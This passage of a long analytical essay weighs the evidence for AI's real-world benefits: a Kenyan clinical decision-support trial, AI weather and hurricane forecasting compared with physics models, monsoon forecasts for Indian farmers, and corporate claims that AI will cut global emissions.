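A stronger test, a randomised trial, was already under way. The global health organisation PATH (2025) had announced it in March 2025, before OpenAI and Penda published their results, and the Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes for 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the possible failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

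Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

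The best estimate is five fewer failures for every 1,000 patients, with a likely range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. If that estimate is right, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. That would be worthwhile, but it is far below the 29,000 visits with treatment errors in the earlier projection. Most errors in a clinic's notes don't make the patient noticeably worse within two weeks, so a count of errors prevented greatly overstates the number of people who benefit.

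As in the earlier study, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial found no difference in whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly, or in how they managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so it may pay for itself, though that comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

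The doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 percent of them and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20 percent of these cases and rejected it in 23 percent. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody pushed clinicians to use the tool, which may have reduced its effect. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4o.

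The tool may still matter a great deal to a few patients. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri said she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Cases like this are too rare to change the result of a trial with 9,347 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

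The publicity was more candid than DeepMind's in 2019. The University of Birmingham used the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but stated directly below it that the trial found no statistically significant difference for patients.

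## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasts are easier to check than hospital tools, because anyone can compare a forecast with the weather a few days later. Google DeepMind has published AI weather models since 2022, and outside researchers and public agencies have tested them against the best conventional forecasts. The newer models match or beat those forecasts on many measures. It is much less certain how many people are safer or better off as a result, because that depends on what they do with a forecast.

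### How a learned forecast works

A conventional forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure only part of the atmosphere, so a weather centre combines their readings with its previous forecast, a process called data assimilation. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps.

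Weather forecasts are usually compared with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many European governments fund together. Its most detailed single forecast, HRES, takes about an hour to calculate ten days of weather. ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so the spread of the ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

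GraphCast, DeepMind's first global model of this kind, replaces the equations but still needs the starting estimate. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, described how it works:

1. The model takes in two states of the world's weather, the current one and the one from six hours earlier. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, for each of about a million grid points.
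2. A neural network predicts the state six hours ahead.
3. The model treats that prediction as the new current state and predicts the next six hours. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast.

GraphCast learned from data for 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reanalysis by ECMWF. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by running one modern forecasting system over decades of old observations. Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and ERA5. It began with single-step forecasts and later used chains of up to twelve steps, covering three days, to limit the errors that build up over that time. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. The trained network could produce a ten-day forecast on a single chip in under a minute.

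### The benchmark results

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 targets, each a combination of a weather variable, a height and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of them. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, far above the weather people experience.

The squared error favours GraphCast somewhat, because a model can lower it by smoothing out uncertain details. Lam and colleagues therefore also compared the two after optimally smoothing the HRES forecasts, and GraphCast still had the lower error on 88 percent of the targets. The journal Science published the work in 2023.

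GraphCast gives only one forecast and no estimate of its uncertainty. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that produces an ensemble of forecasts. The model refines random noise into a plausible state of the weather 12 hours ahead, so different noise produces a different forecast. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets for 2019. ECMWF has since made its ensemble's grid finer, so the comparison is with an older version.

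In November 2025 Google announced a faster successor, *WeatherNext 2* (2025). According to Google's documentation, it is more accurate than the previous model on 99.9 percent of variables and lead times. The previous model was Google's working version of GenCast, also the baseline in the technical paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). The figure therefore measures improvement over another Google model and can't be compared with the earlier percentages. Google has already replaced WeatherNext 2 as its leading model with Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3*, which makes new forecasts every hour.

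An outside test gives a better idea of the gain over conventional forecasting. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared temperature forecasts over land in 2022. On a standard score for probability forecasts, WeatherNext 2's error three days ahead was 25 percent lower than that of ECMWF's raw ensemble.

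But weather services don't usually issue raw forecasts. They first correct them statistically, for example where a model is always too cold in a certain valley. A simple correction of this kind lowered the ensemble's error by 14 percent. Compared with that more realistic alternative, the gain from AI is:

1 − 0.75 / 0.86 ≈ 13 percent

This is about half the headline figure, but still a large improvement for a field that usually advances slowly. The correction was also basic, and weather services often use more elaborate methods, so the gain over a public forecast could be smaller still.

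### Adoption by weather services

Weather services adopted AI unusually quickly. ECMWF built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and began running it operationally in February 2025. An ensemble version followed in July. Both run alongside its physics-based system.

The US National Weather Service introduced its own AI models in December 2025. The main model, AIGFS, reportedly began as GraphCast, which the agency retrained on American weather analyses. Researchers had already tried the same approach with Canadian data in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024). DeepMind had made such retraining possible by publishing GraphCast's code and trained network.

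The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time in the 2025 season. One of them was a version of DeepMind's technology built for tropical cyclones, the family of storms that includes hurricanes. The NHC's forecasters look at many models and write the official forecast themselves. Forecasts from some of the AI models didn't reliably arrive in time for them to use.

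### Hurricane forecasts in 2025

Every year the NHC compares its own forecasts and the models' forecasts with the paths and wind speeds it determines after each storm. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. Track error is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual position, here in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the difference between a storm's predicted and actual maximum wind speed, in knots (1.85 km/h each).

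| Average error in 2025 | NHC official | Google DeepMind | ECMWF physics model | US physics model (GFS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days ahead | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days ahead | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 |
| Atlantic intensity, 3 days ahead | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
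| Atlantic intensity, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 3 days ahead | 10.5 | 12.9 | 20.3 | 17.1 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 5 days ahead | 14.2 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 18.5 |

DeepMind's model was the best single model for predicting storm tracks. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, its average error was 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of the main US physics model. For intensity, it roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic and did worse in the eastern Pacific. In the 2023 to 2025 seasons, human forecasters were also better at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly than the models they had in real time.

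The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many of these are for the same few storms. DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first storms of the season, so the comparison excludes those storms for every model.

ECMWF's AI model had more mixed results that season. Local 10, a Florida television station, reported in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that the model predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physics model but showed no skill on intensity. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the physics model also had little or no skill on intensity. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the AI model's intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

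### The 2026 season so far

The NHC usually publishes its official verification the following spring, so only preliminary figures exist for 2026. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, calculated errors for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that DeepMind's model again had the lowest track errors, as much as 30 percent lower than the official forecast's at five days ahead. The model was about as accurate as the NHC on intensity. HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases, had the best intensity results.

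A forecast can be accurate on average and still be awkward to use. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predictions jumped back and forth between runs. The NHC moved its forecast steadily eastward, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. Officials ordering an evacuation need a forecast that won't reverse six hours later, so the NHC gives up some accuracy for consistency.

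### What the hurricane figures say about AI's effect

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center could see DeepMind's predictions when they wrote the official forecast, so it doesn't show what they would have predicted without AI. The center's figures may already include some of the model's benefit.

The NHC's Atlantic track errors in 2025 were 5 to 14 percent below the average of the previous five years, but this doesn't settle the question either, because some further improvement was likely anyway. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) found that errors had already reached record lows at every lead time in 2024, the year before AI models entered live use. Better physics models, satellites and computers had improved forecasts for one to three days ahead by about 75 percent over roughly two decades.

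When Google published a paper on cyclone forecasting in Nature in August, it described the model as "roughly a decade of meteorological progress" (Google, 2026). The long-term trend in forecast errors allows a rough check of this claim. A fall of 75 percent over 20 years is about 7 percent a year. At that pace, an error 18 percent below the NHC's would be worth about three years of progress, and an error 35 percent below that of ECMWF's physics model about six. Google may have used a different comparison, and progress has slowed in some areas recently, which would make the same gain worth more years. Still, "a decade" looks generous for three-day Atlantic tracks.

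### The share that belongs to public agencies

Google's engineers designed and trained the networks, and the company has shared much of their work for free. GraphCast has been public for years, and Google released WeatherNext 2 to researchers in August 2026.

The models learned from data that public agencies had spent decades collecting and processing. Lam and colleagues acknowledged that their method "depends critically" on such data and isn't a replacement for traditional forecasting. Each new forecast from GraphCast or WeatherNext 2 also starts from an estimate of the current weather that a public centre makes with its physics-based system. Researchers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, but the leading AI models would lose the estimates they start from if governments closed their physics-based centres today.

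Scientists at public institutions also helped build the hurricane model. Michigan Public reported that Google's engineers worked closely with the NHC and with a research institute at Colorado State University. Google's documentation also credits the UK's Met Office.

Other developers were also building AI weather models. The Chinese company Huawei published Pangu-Weather about a month before GraphCast appeared, although GraphCast was more accurate on 99 percent of the 252 targets Huawei had reported. ECMWF soon had its own model. Without DeepMind, AI weather forecasting would therefore probably have arrived at about the same time but been less accurate. DeepMind's contribution looks more distinctive in hurricane forecasting. In 2025, its model predicted both track and intensity well, while ECMWF's AI model did not.

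### Record-breaking weather

Average accuracy scores are based mostly on ordinary days, but forecasts matter most when the weather is extreme. AI models might be expected to fail then, because they learn from past weather, which by definition includes nothing as extreme as a new record.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking weather. They looked for places where the temperature or wind went beyond anything in ERA5 for the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

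The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, with larger errors when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with unprecedented weather, and that AI ensembles would probably have the same problem.

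Another explanation for much of this result is that GraphCast's training rewards predicting the average of all plausible outcomes. If the local record is 40°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, a perfect model of this kind will forecast 39°C, even though there is a 50 percent chance of a record. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 42°C.

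Scoring only the days when a record occurred also favours models that predict records too often, because false alarms don't count. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran further checks, including one limited to cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still performed better.

A broader comparison by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the ranking of the models depends on the score used. HRES did best when the score counted only records that actually occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. HRES missed fewer records than the AI models but raised more false alarms. One of the scores can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours models that forecast records less often. For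 a city deciding whether to open cooling centres, a miss is probably worse than a false alarm, so HRES could be more useful than an uncorrected GraphCast forecast.

### Tests of AI ensembles

An ensemble avoids the problem with averages because some of its forecasts can show 36°C and others 42°C. Wessel and colleagues tested Google's two ensemble models on heat records in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24 percent better than ECMWF's raw ensemble at predicting the probability of a record. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

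For the London heatwave of 19 July 2022, all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts were too low even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave the actual temperature a substantial probability.

Statistical correction reduced the share of records that ECMWF's ensemble missed entirely to 9–16 percent, about the same as WeatherNext 2's share. But the corrected forecasts predicted records too often, and the AI models had better overall scores.

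The result depends partly on which dataset is used to check the forecasts. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis are both careful estimates of the same weather, but they differ on where records occurred. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The figures above use the operational analysis, on which Google had fine-tuned its models. When the models were checked against ERA5, their advantage shrank, and ECMWF's ensemble sometimes did better.

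Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was still better at forecasting record-breaking weather, by 10 percent three days ahead and 19 percent three and a half days ahead. But its ensemble entirely missed about half of the records set at the stations, while ECMWF's missed more than 60 percent.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles and found an advantage for both heat and cold records. The advantage grew as heat records became more extreme, but for wind it shrank for the most extreme records and at longer lead times. These findings are strong evidence against the prediction that AI ensembles would also fail on record heat, although both studies cover only 2022. The findings don't show how well the models handle unprecedented rainfall or the strongest storms, which are too rare for this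 kind of test.

### From a better score to a better decision

A more accurate forecast helps only if it changes what someone does, and meteorologists have a simple model of when that happens. Suppose a city can prepare for a heatwave for $50,000, and would lose $1 million if the heatwave came and it had not prepared. It should prepare whenever the probability of a heatwave is above:

50,000 / 1,000,000 = 5 percent

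A better forecast that raises the probability from 3 to 8 percent leads the city to prepare when it otherwise would not have, but one that raises it from 20 to 40 percent brings no gain because the city does the same thing either way.

Price and colleagues used this model to estimate GenCast's economic value. With the same ratio of costs to losses as in the example, GenCast's forecasts of extreme heat one day ahead were worth 1.9 times as much as those from ECMWF's ensemble. This estimate assumes that people know their costs, believe the forecast and always make the best choice, and it doesn't include any real city's spending or losses.

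No one appears to have measured how many lives have been saved by DeepMind's hurricane forecasts or by any other AI weather model. The US National Hurricane Center issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds arrive. For Atlantic forecasts made that far ahead in 2025, the average track error was 41.4 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 49.2 for the official forecast, a difference of 7.8 nautical miles (about 14 km). That could change which towns at the edge of a storm's path receive a warning, but many towns would receive the same warning either way.

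Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, shows how hard it is to assign credit. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's track best, according to NOAA, the US agency that includes the NHC. But the official forecast was almost as good, and the one issued four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. To estimate how many lives the model saved, a researcher would have to know what forecasters would have predicted without it, which warnings would have been different, and who would have acted on them.

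### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In May and June 2025, the Indian agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states text messages predicting when the monsoon's continuous rains would begin. Many Indian farmers depend on these rains. If they sow too early and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die, and if they sow too late, they lose part of the growing season.

Researchers at the University of Chicago led the evaluation of forecasting models for the ministry. The forecast they produced reportedly combined ECMWF's AIFS, historical rainfall records and NeuralGCM, a Google model that joins conventional physics equations with learned components. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. The forecast correctly predicted an unusual, weeks-long pause in the monsoon's progress.

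Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* described the programme as "real-world impact" and said it helped farmers adjust their planting decisions. The 38 million figure is the number of farmers who were sent a forecast, not the number who read it, believed it or planted differently.

The programme included a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. Farmers in some areas received a voice call as well as a text message, while the others received only the text message. Precision Development examined whether farmers remembered the forecasts, understood them and changed their planting. Because both groups received the forecast, the comparison can show whether adding a call makes it more effective, but not what effect the forecast itself had.

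### The randomised trial in Telangana

The best evidence that monsoon forecasts can change farming comes from an earlier experiment in the southern state of Telangana. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. Farmers in one group received a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, those in another were offered insurance, and the rest received neither.

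Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land and spent less on some supplies. Those who received a better forecast than they had expected spent more on supplies such as seed and fertiliser. The forecast also changed which crops farmers chose, while insurance led them to invest more without changing their crops. Because the villages were assigned at random, these differences can be attributed to the forecast.

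The effect on income is harder to express in one number because it depends on whether the forecast is favorable. A farmer who hears that the rains will be late and plants less will probably also harvest less. That farmer benefits by not wasting money on a poor season or by earning income from other work, so the size of the harvest is the wrong measure of success in this case. An evaluator has to look at the whole household's finances and separate farmers who received favorable forecasts from those who received unfavorable ones.

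The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, a German research centre, produced Telangana's forecast, not Google or any other AI lab. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, the forecast arrives about 40 days before the monsoon and was correct in about 73 percent of the past years on which researchers tested it. The trial is therefore strong evidence that farmers use a forecast they trust, but it doesn't measure the benefit of AI.

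Its results also may not carry over to the 2025 programme. The text messages came two to four weeks before the rains, when some farmers may already have bought seed or rented land, and a text message is easy to overlook. A trial of the AI forecasts would need a group of villages that did not receive them. A second group given the best conventional forecast would show how much of any gain came from AI.

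## Claims that AI will cut global emissions

In November 2023, Google executives Matias and Brandt (2023) wrote in *Accelerating climate action with AI* that AI could help cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. They compared this to the total annual emissions of the European Union.

The claim includes an amount and a date, but Matias and Brandt wrote only that AI "has the potential" to cut emissions this much. If emissions don't fall, Google can reply that the world didn't use AI widely enough. The strength of the claim therefore depends on the evidence for that potential.

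### The origin of the 5 to 10 percent

Matias and Brandt took the figure from *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), a report by the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which describes it as "commissioned by and co-authored with Google". Dannouni and colleagues took the figure from a "2021 BCG study", which is a short article on BCG's website by Degot, Duranton and colleagues, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*.

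The original evidence is a single sentence in that article. Degot and colleagues wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can reduce emissions by 5 to 10 percent. They then applied those percentages to the world's total of about 53 billion tonnes a year:

53 × 0.05 = 2.65 billion tonnes

53 × 0.10 = 5.3 billion tonnes

The article doesn't give the number of clients, the method of measurement or any comparison with similar companies. It describes two clients, a steelmaker that cut its emissions by 3 percent and an oil and gas company that cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5 percent. Both cuts fell short of the range. Degot and colleagues explain that the steelmaker was already efficient, and they expect cuts of 5 to 10 percent across the steel industry. The oil company saved 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year, which implies total emissions of about 350,000 tonnes. That is very little for a major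 oil company, so the percentage probably covers only part of its operations.

Even if the average client did save 5 to 10 percent, global emissions might not fall by the same share. BCG's clients tend to be large companies with plenty of data, and these clients had chosen to pay for an AI project. Global emissions also come from cattle, cleared forests, old cars and home boilers. Degot and colleagues did include the condition "if AI were applied to all emissions", and they set no date for the reduction.

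Later versions of the claim sounded firmer. Dannouni and colleagues added the 2030 date, and in a 2023 opinion article in Fortune, Google and BCG executives introduced the figure with the words "Research shows". Google repeated the figure in a 2025 policy proposal to the European Union, which ESG News covered in *Google Releases AI Policy Roadmap to Help EU Achieve Climate Neutrality*.

Dannouni and colleagues cited two other estimates. In one, Microsoft and the consulting firm PwC estimated that using AI in four sectors could cut global emissions by 4 percent. In the other, a Capgemini survey, companies already using AI for climate work reported cuts of 11 to 14 percent. Dannouni and colleagues define AI broadly enough to include "advanced analytics", so some of the promised savings could come from ordinary statistics.

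### A study of 154 climate claims

The climate analyst Joshi (2026) had traced the same chain of citations in *The AI Climate Hoax*, then examined how well companies and institutions back up such claims more generally. His website lists six organisations that supported the study, most of them campaign groups, including Friends of the Earth U.S. and Beyond Fossil Fuels.

Joshi searched online for prominent documents that news coverage often repeated, and analysed eight:

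- two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), by the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy
- a 2025 paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and co-authors
- Google's 2025 environmental report
- four publications by Microsoft or its staff

He found 154 separate claims that some use of AI reduces emissions, and recorded the strongest type of source cited for each.

| Strongest source cited | Share of claims |
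|---|---|
| Published academic work | 26 percent |
| Company reports and websites | 29 percent |
| News media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished research | 8 percent |
| None | 36 percent |

Some of the citations were very weak. The IEA wrote that AI could prevent up to half of the material waste in construction, but it cited the website of a cost-estimating company, where Joshi found no evidence for the number.

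Joshi also sorted the claims by type of AI. Only 4 of the 154 involved general-purpose generative tools such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or video, and all 4 came from a 2023 Microsoft document. The other 150 involved what he calls "traditional" AI, the older kinds that mostly predict, classify or control things. Yet in the forecasts he cites, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. He concludes that companies are using the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the emissions of generative AI.

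The study covered only eight hand-picked documents, half of them from Microsoft, so it can't represent every climate claim about AI. Joshi graded sources by type, not by whether they supported the claim, so a poor journal article would score higher than a careful measurement by a company. A claim without a citation may still be true.

The 97 percent depends on his definitions too. He counted narrow generative systems as traditional, including chatbots trained only on climate reports and models that propose new chemical structures. A count of claims also doesn't measure the size of the claimed savings, and one large saving could outweigh a hundred small ones. Even so, the basic distinction holds up well. DeepMind's cooling controller, for example, is a specialised system that Google could run without building a chatbot.

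Joshi concludes that claims of billion-tonne savings "are not well founded". He also writes that the assertion that AI's climate benefits will outweigh its harm "lacks any credible basis", but his method doesn't support a conclusion that strong. He left out the mathematical models behind the largest estimates, arguing that they rest partly on the same weak examples. He would have had to test the assumptions behind those estimates to reject them.

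### The estimates of the IEA and Stern

The strongest case for large savings comes from modelling. The IEA estimated that if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications, emissions in 2035 would be 1.4 billion tonnes lower, about 4 percent of the energy sector's total. The estimate excludes any scientific breakthroughs that AI might bring.

The IEA assumed that AI would be used very widely but would bring only modest savings in each setting. It assumed, for instance, that energy-intensive factories would save 2 to 6 percent, and that better control of heating and air conditioning would save around 10 percent of a building's energy. In road freight, it assumed that 50 to 70 percent of fleets would use AI to plan their operations, depending on the country.

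On these assumptions, AI would cut emissions by several times the amount that all data centres emit. To offset data centre emissions in the IEA's main forecast, the applications would need to reach about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15 percent of other light industry. But the IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" towards widespread adoption, and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Many companies lack the data, equipment or skilled staff to adopt the applications.

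The IEA thanked Google and Microsoft for supporting its work, and its reviewers included staff from both companies and from OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Independent experts on computing's energy use, such as Jonathan Koomey, also reviewed the work, and the published caveats are unflattering to the industry.

Stern and his co-authors reached a higher figure. According to a summary by the London School of Economics (LSE), they estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in power, transport and food. Trellis, a sustainability news site, reported that they put the added emissions from AI's own electricity use at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Even the least favourable combination leaves a net saving:

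3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 billion tonnes a year

This result depends on large changes in behaviour and technology. Adoption of alternative proteins, such as plant-based substitutes for meat, reaches 8 to 14 percent without AI, compared with 18 to 33 percent in an "ambitious" AI scenario and 27 to 50 percent in a "highly ambitious" one. AI might help make these foods cheaper and tastier, but people would still have to want them. Stern and his co-authors also assume that AI can raise the load factor of solar and wind power (actual output as a share of the maximum) by as much as 20 percent. That is a lot for software to achieve, because their output depends mostly on the weather.

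| Estimate | Annual saving | Year | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, as Google used it | 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes | 2030 | Clients' savings apply to all emissions |
| IEA | 1.4 billion tonnes | 2035 | Wide adoption of existing applications |
| Stern and co-authors | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes | 2035 | Large changes in power, transport and food |

Stern's estimate is similar in size to Google's but is for a date five years later. The IEA's is about half of Google's lower figure, partly because it covers fewer sources of emissions. The Stern and IEA models are much better evidence than BCG's experience with clients, because readers can examine their assumptions. However, they estimate what AI could do under favourable conditions rather than measure what it has done so far.

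### How Google counts "enabled" reductions

Google also publishes yearly estimates of the emissions reductions that particular products "enable", meaning cuts they help others make. Brandt (2026) wrote in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that nine Google products enabled reductions of 41 million tonnes in 2025. The nine include Nest thermostats (which adjust a home's heating automatically), fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, and driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company.

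Brandt compared the 41 million tonnes to Google's own emissions, which she put at roughly a third as much. Axios reported that those emissions had reached a record. Her comparison uses Google's narrower "ambition-based" total, which leaves out some supply-chain emissions. Including them would make the 41 million tonnes a smaller multiple of Google's emissions.

The 41 million tonnes is about 1.5 percent of 2.65 billion tonnes, the low end of the range Google promoted for AI as a whole. Other companies' products would add to the 41 million tonnes, but nobody keeps a reliable total.

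To calculate an enabled reduction, Google has to estimate what emissions would have been without its product, and the choice of this baseline can matter more than the product itself. For example, Google said that Solar API, a tool that uses aerial images to estimate how much solar power a roof could produce, helped partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024. Joshi found in the footnotes that this was the entire saving from the rooftop panels the tool had helped to plan. The baseline therefore assumed that none of those panels would have been installed without the tool. Many of the owners would presumably have installed them anyway after an ordinary roof survey, and only the additional panels are a benefit of the tool. Google did make the cautious choice to count one year of savings from Solar API rather than savings over the panels' whole lifetime, according to its *Methodology for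 enabled emissions reductions*.

Google must also make assumptions about behaviour. A fuel-efficient route saves fuel only if the driver follows it and would otherwise have taken one that used more. A smart thermostat saves little in a home whose owner already turned the heating down at night.

Adding up the results risks double counting. Google estimates the savings from each of the nine products separately and then combines the totals, so it could count the same car journey under both fuel-efficient routing and alternative route suggestions. Several companies can also count the same tonnes, since a solar panel's maker, its installer and the software company may each report the full saving.

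The total can also grow when more products are counted. SDG News' *Google’s 2025 Environmental Report Reveals AI-Driven Climate Impact Amid Soaring Energy Demand* gives 26 million tonnes for 2024 from only five products, so the increase to 41 million tonnes doesn't show how much more those five saved.

### A baseline that reverses the result

An invented example shows how much a claimed emissions cut can depend on the baseline. Suppose a company's electric robotaxis make 1,000 trips of equal length in a city. Each trip causes 0.8 kg of emissions, including those from the electricity used to drive empty between passengers. The same trip causes 2 kg in a petrol car and 0.4 kg per passenger on a bus.

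If the company assumes that every passenger would otherwise have driven a petrol car, the robotaxis save:

(1,000 × 2) − (1,000 × 0.8) = 1,200 kg

Now suppose a survey finds that only 250 of the trips replaced a petrol car. Another 500 replaced a bus journey, and the remaining 250 would not have happened at all. The saving becomes:

(250 × 2) + (500 × 0.4) + (250 × 0) − (1,000 × 0.8) = −100 kg

The same robotaxis on the same trips now increase emissions by 100 kg. Even this baseline may understate the increase, because a bus that runs anyway emits almost nothing extra for one more passenger. But cleaner electricity would reduce the robotaxis' emissions and could make them a net saving again.

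### Rebound

The 250 extra trips in the example are a rebound effect, which occurs when people use something more because it has become cheaper or easier to use. Rebound usually cancels part of a saving but can cancel all of it. The IEA expects self-driving cars to use over 20 percent less fuel than conventional ones, but it also cites studies in which people travel further by car once self-driving cars are common.

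AI can also make fossil fuels cheaper. The IEA estimates that it could cut the cost of new deepwater oil projects by up to 10 percent. In a separate illustration, the IEA calculates that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel of oil would add as much to global emissions as 20 million cars. The IEA did not set an upper limit on rebound effects because they are too uncertain.

Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) acknowledged that a reduction in one area can lead to an increase in another, and that such effects are hard to control for but "must be considered".

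Rebound can also occur across the whole economy. In a 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save 3 percent of the world's final energy use by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adoption. It also estimated that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 percent that year. The extra demand could cancel much of the saving or exceed it, although people would be richer. The IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to affect demand far more than this extra growth does.

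## How the promise of benefits changes the risks people accept

Hospitals, governments and voters usually have to decide whether to accept a new technology's risks while its benefits are still a forecast. The promise of those benefits can lead people to accept the same risk because they expect more in return, or to believe that the risk is smaller. Psychologists have good experimental evidence of the second effect, although most of it concerns older technologies such as nuclear power.

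### Starr's rule

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to calculate from past behaviour how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. He compared death rates in activities such as mining, driving and flying with estimates of what each was worth in money. He concluded that the acceptable risk was roughly proportional to the third power of the benefit. Doubling a benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by eight:

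2³ = 8

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) quote Starr as saying that the benefits may be "real or imagined". Under his rule, people who believe a promise of benefits accept more risk, whether or not the promise comes true.

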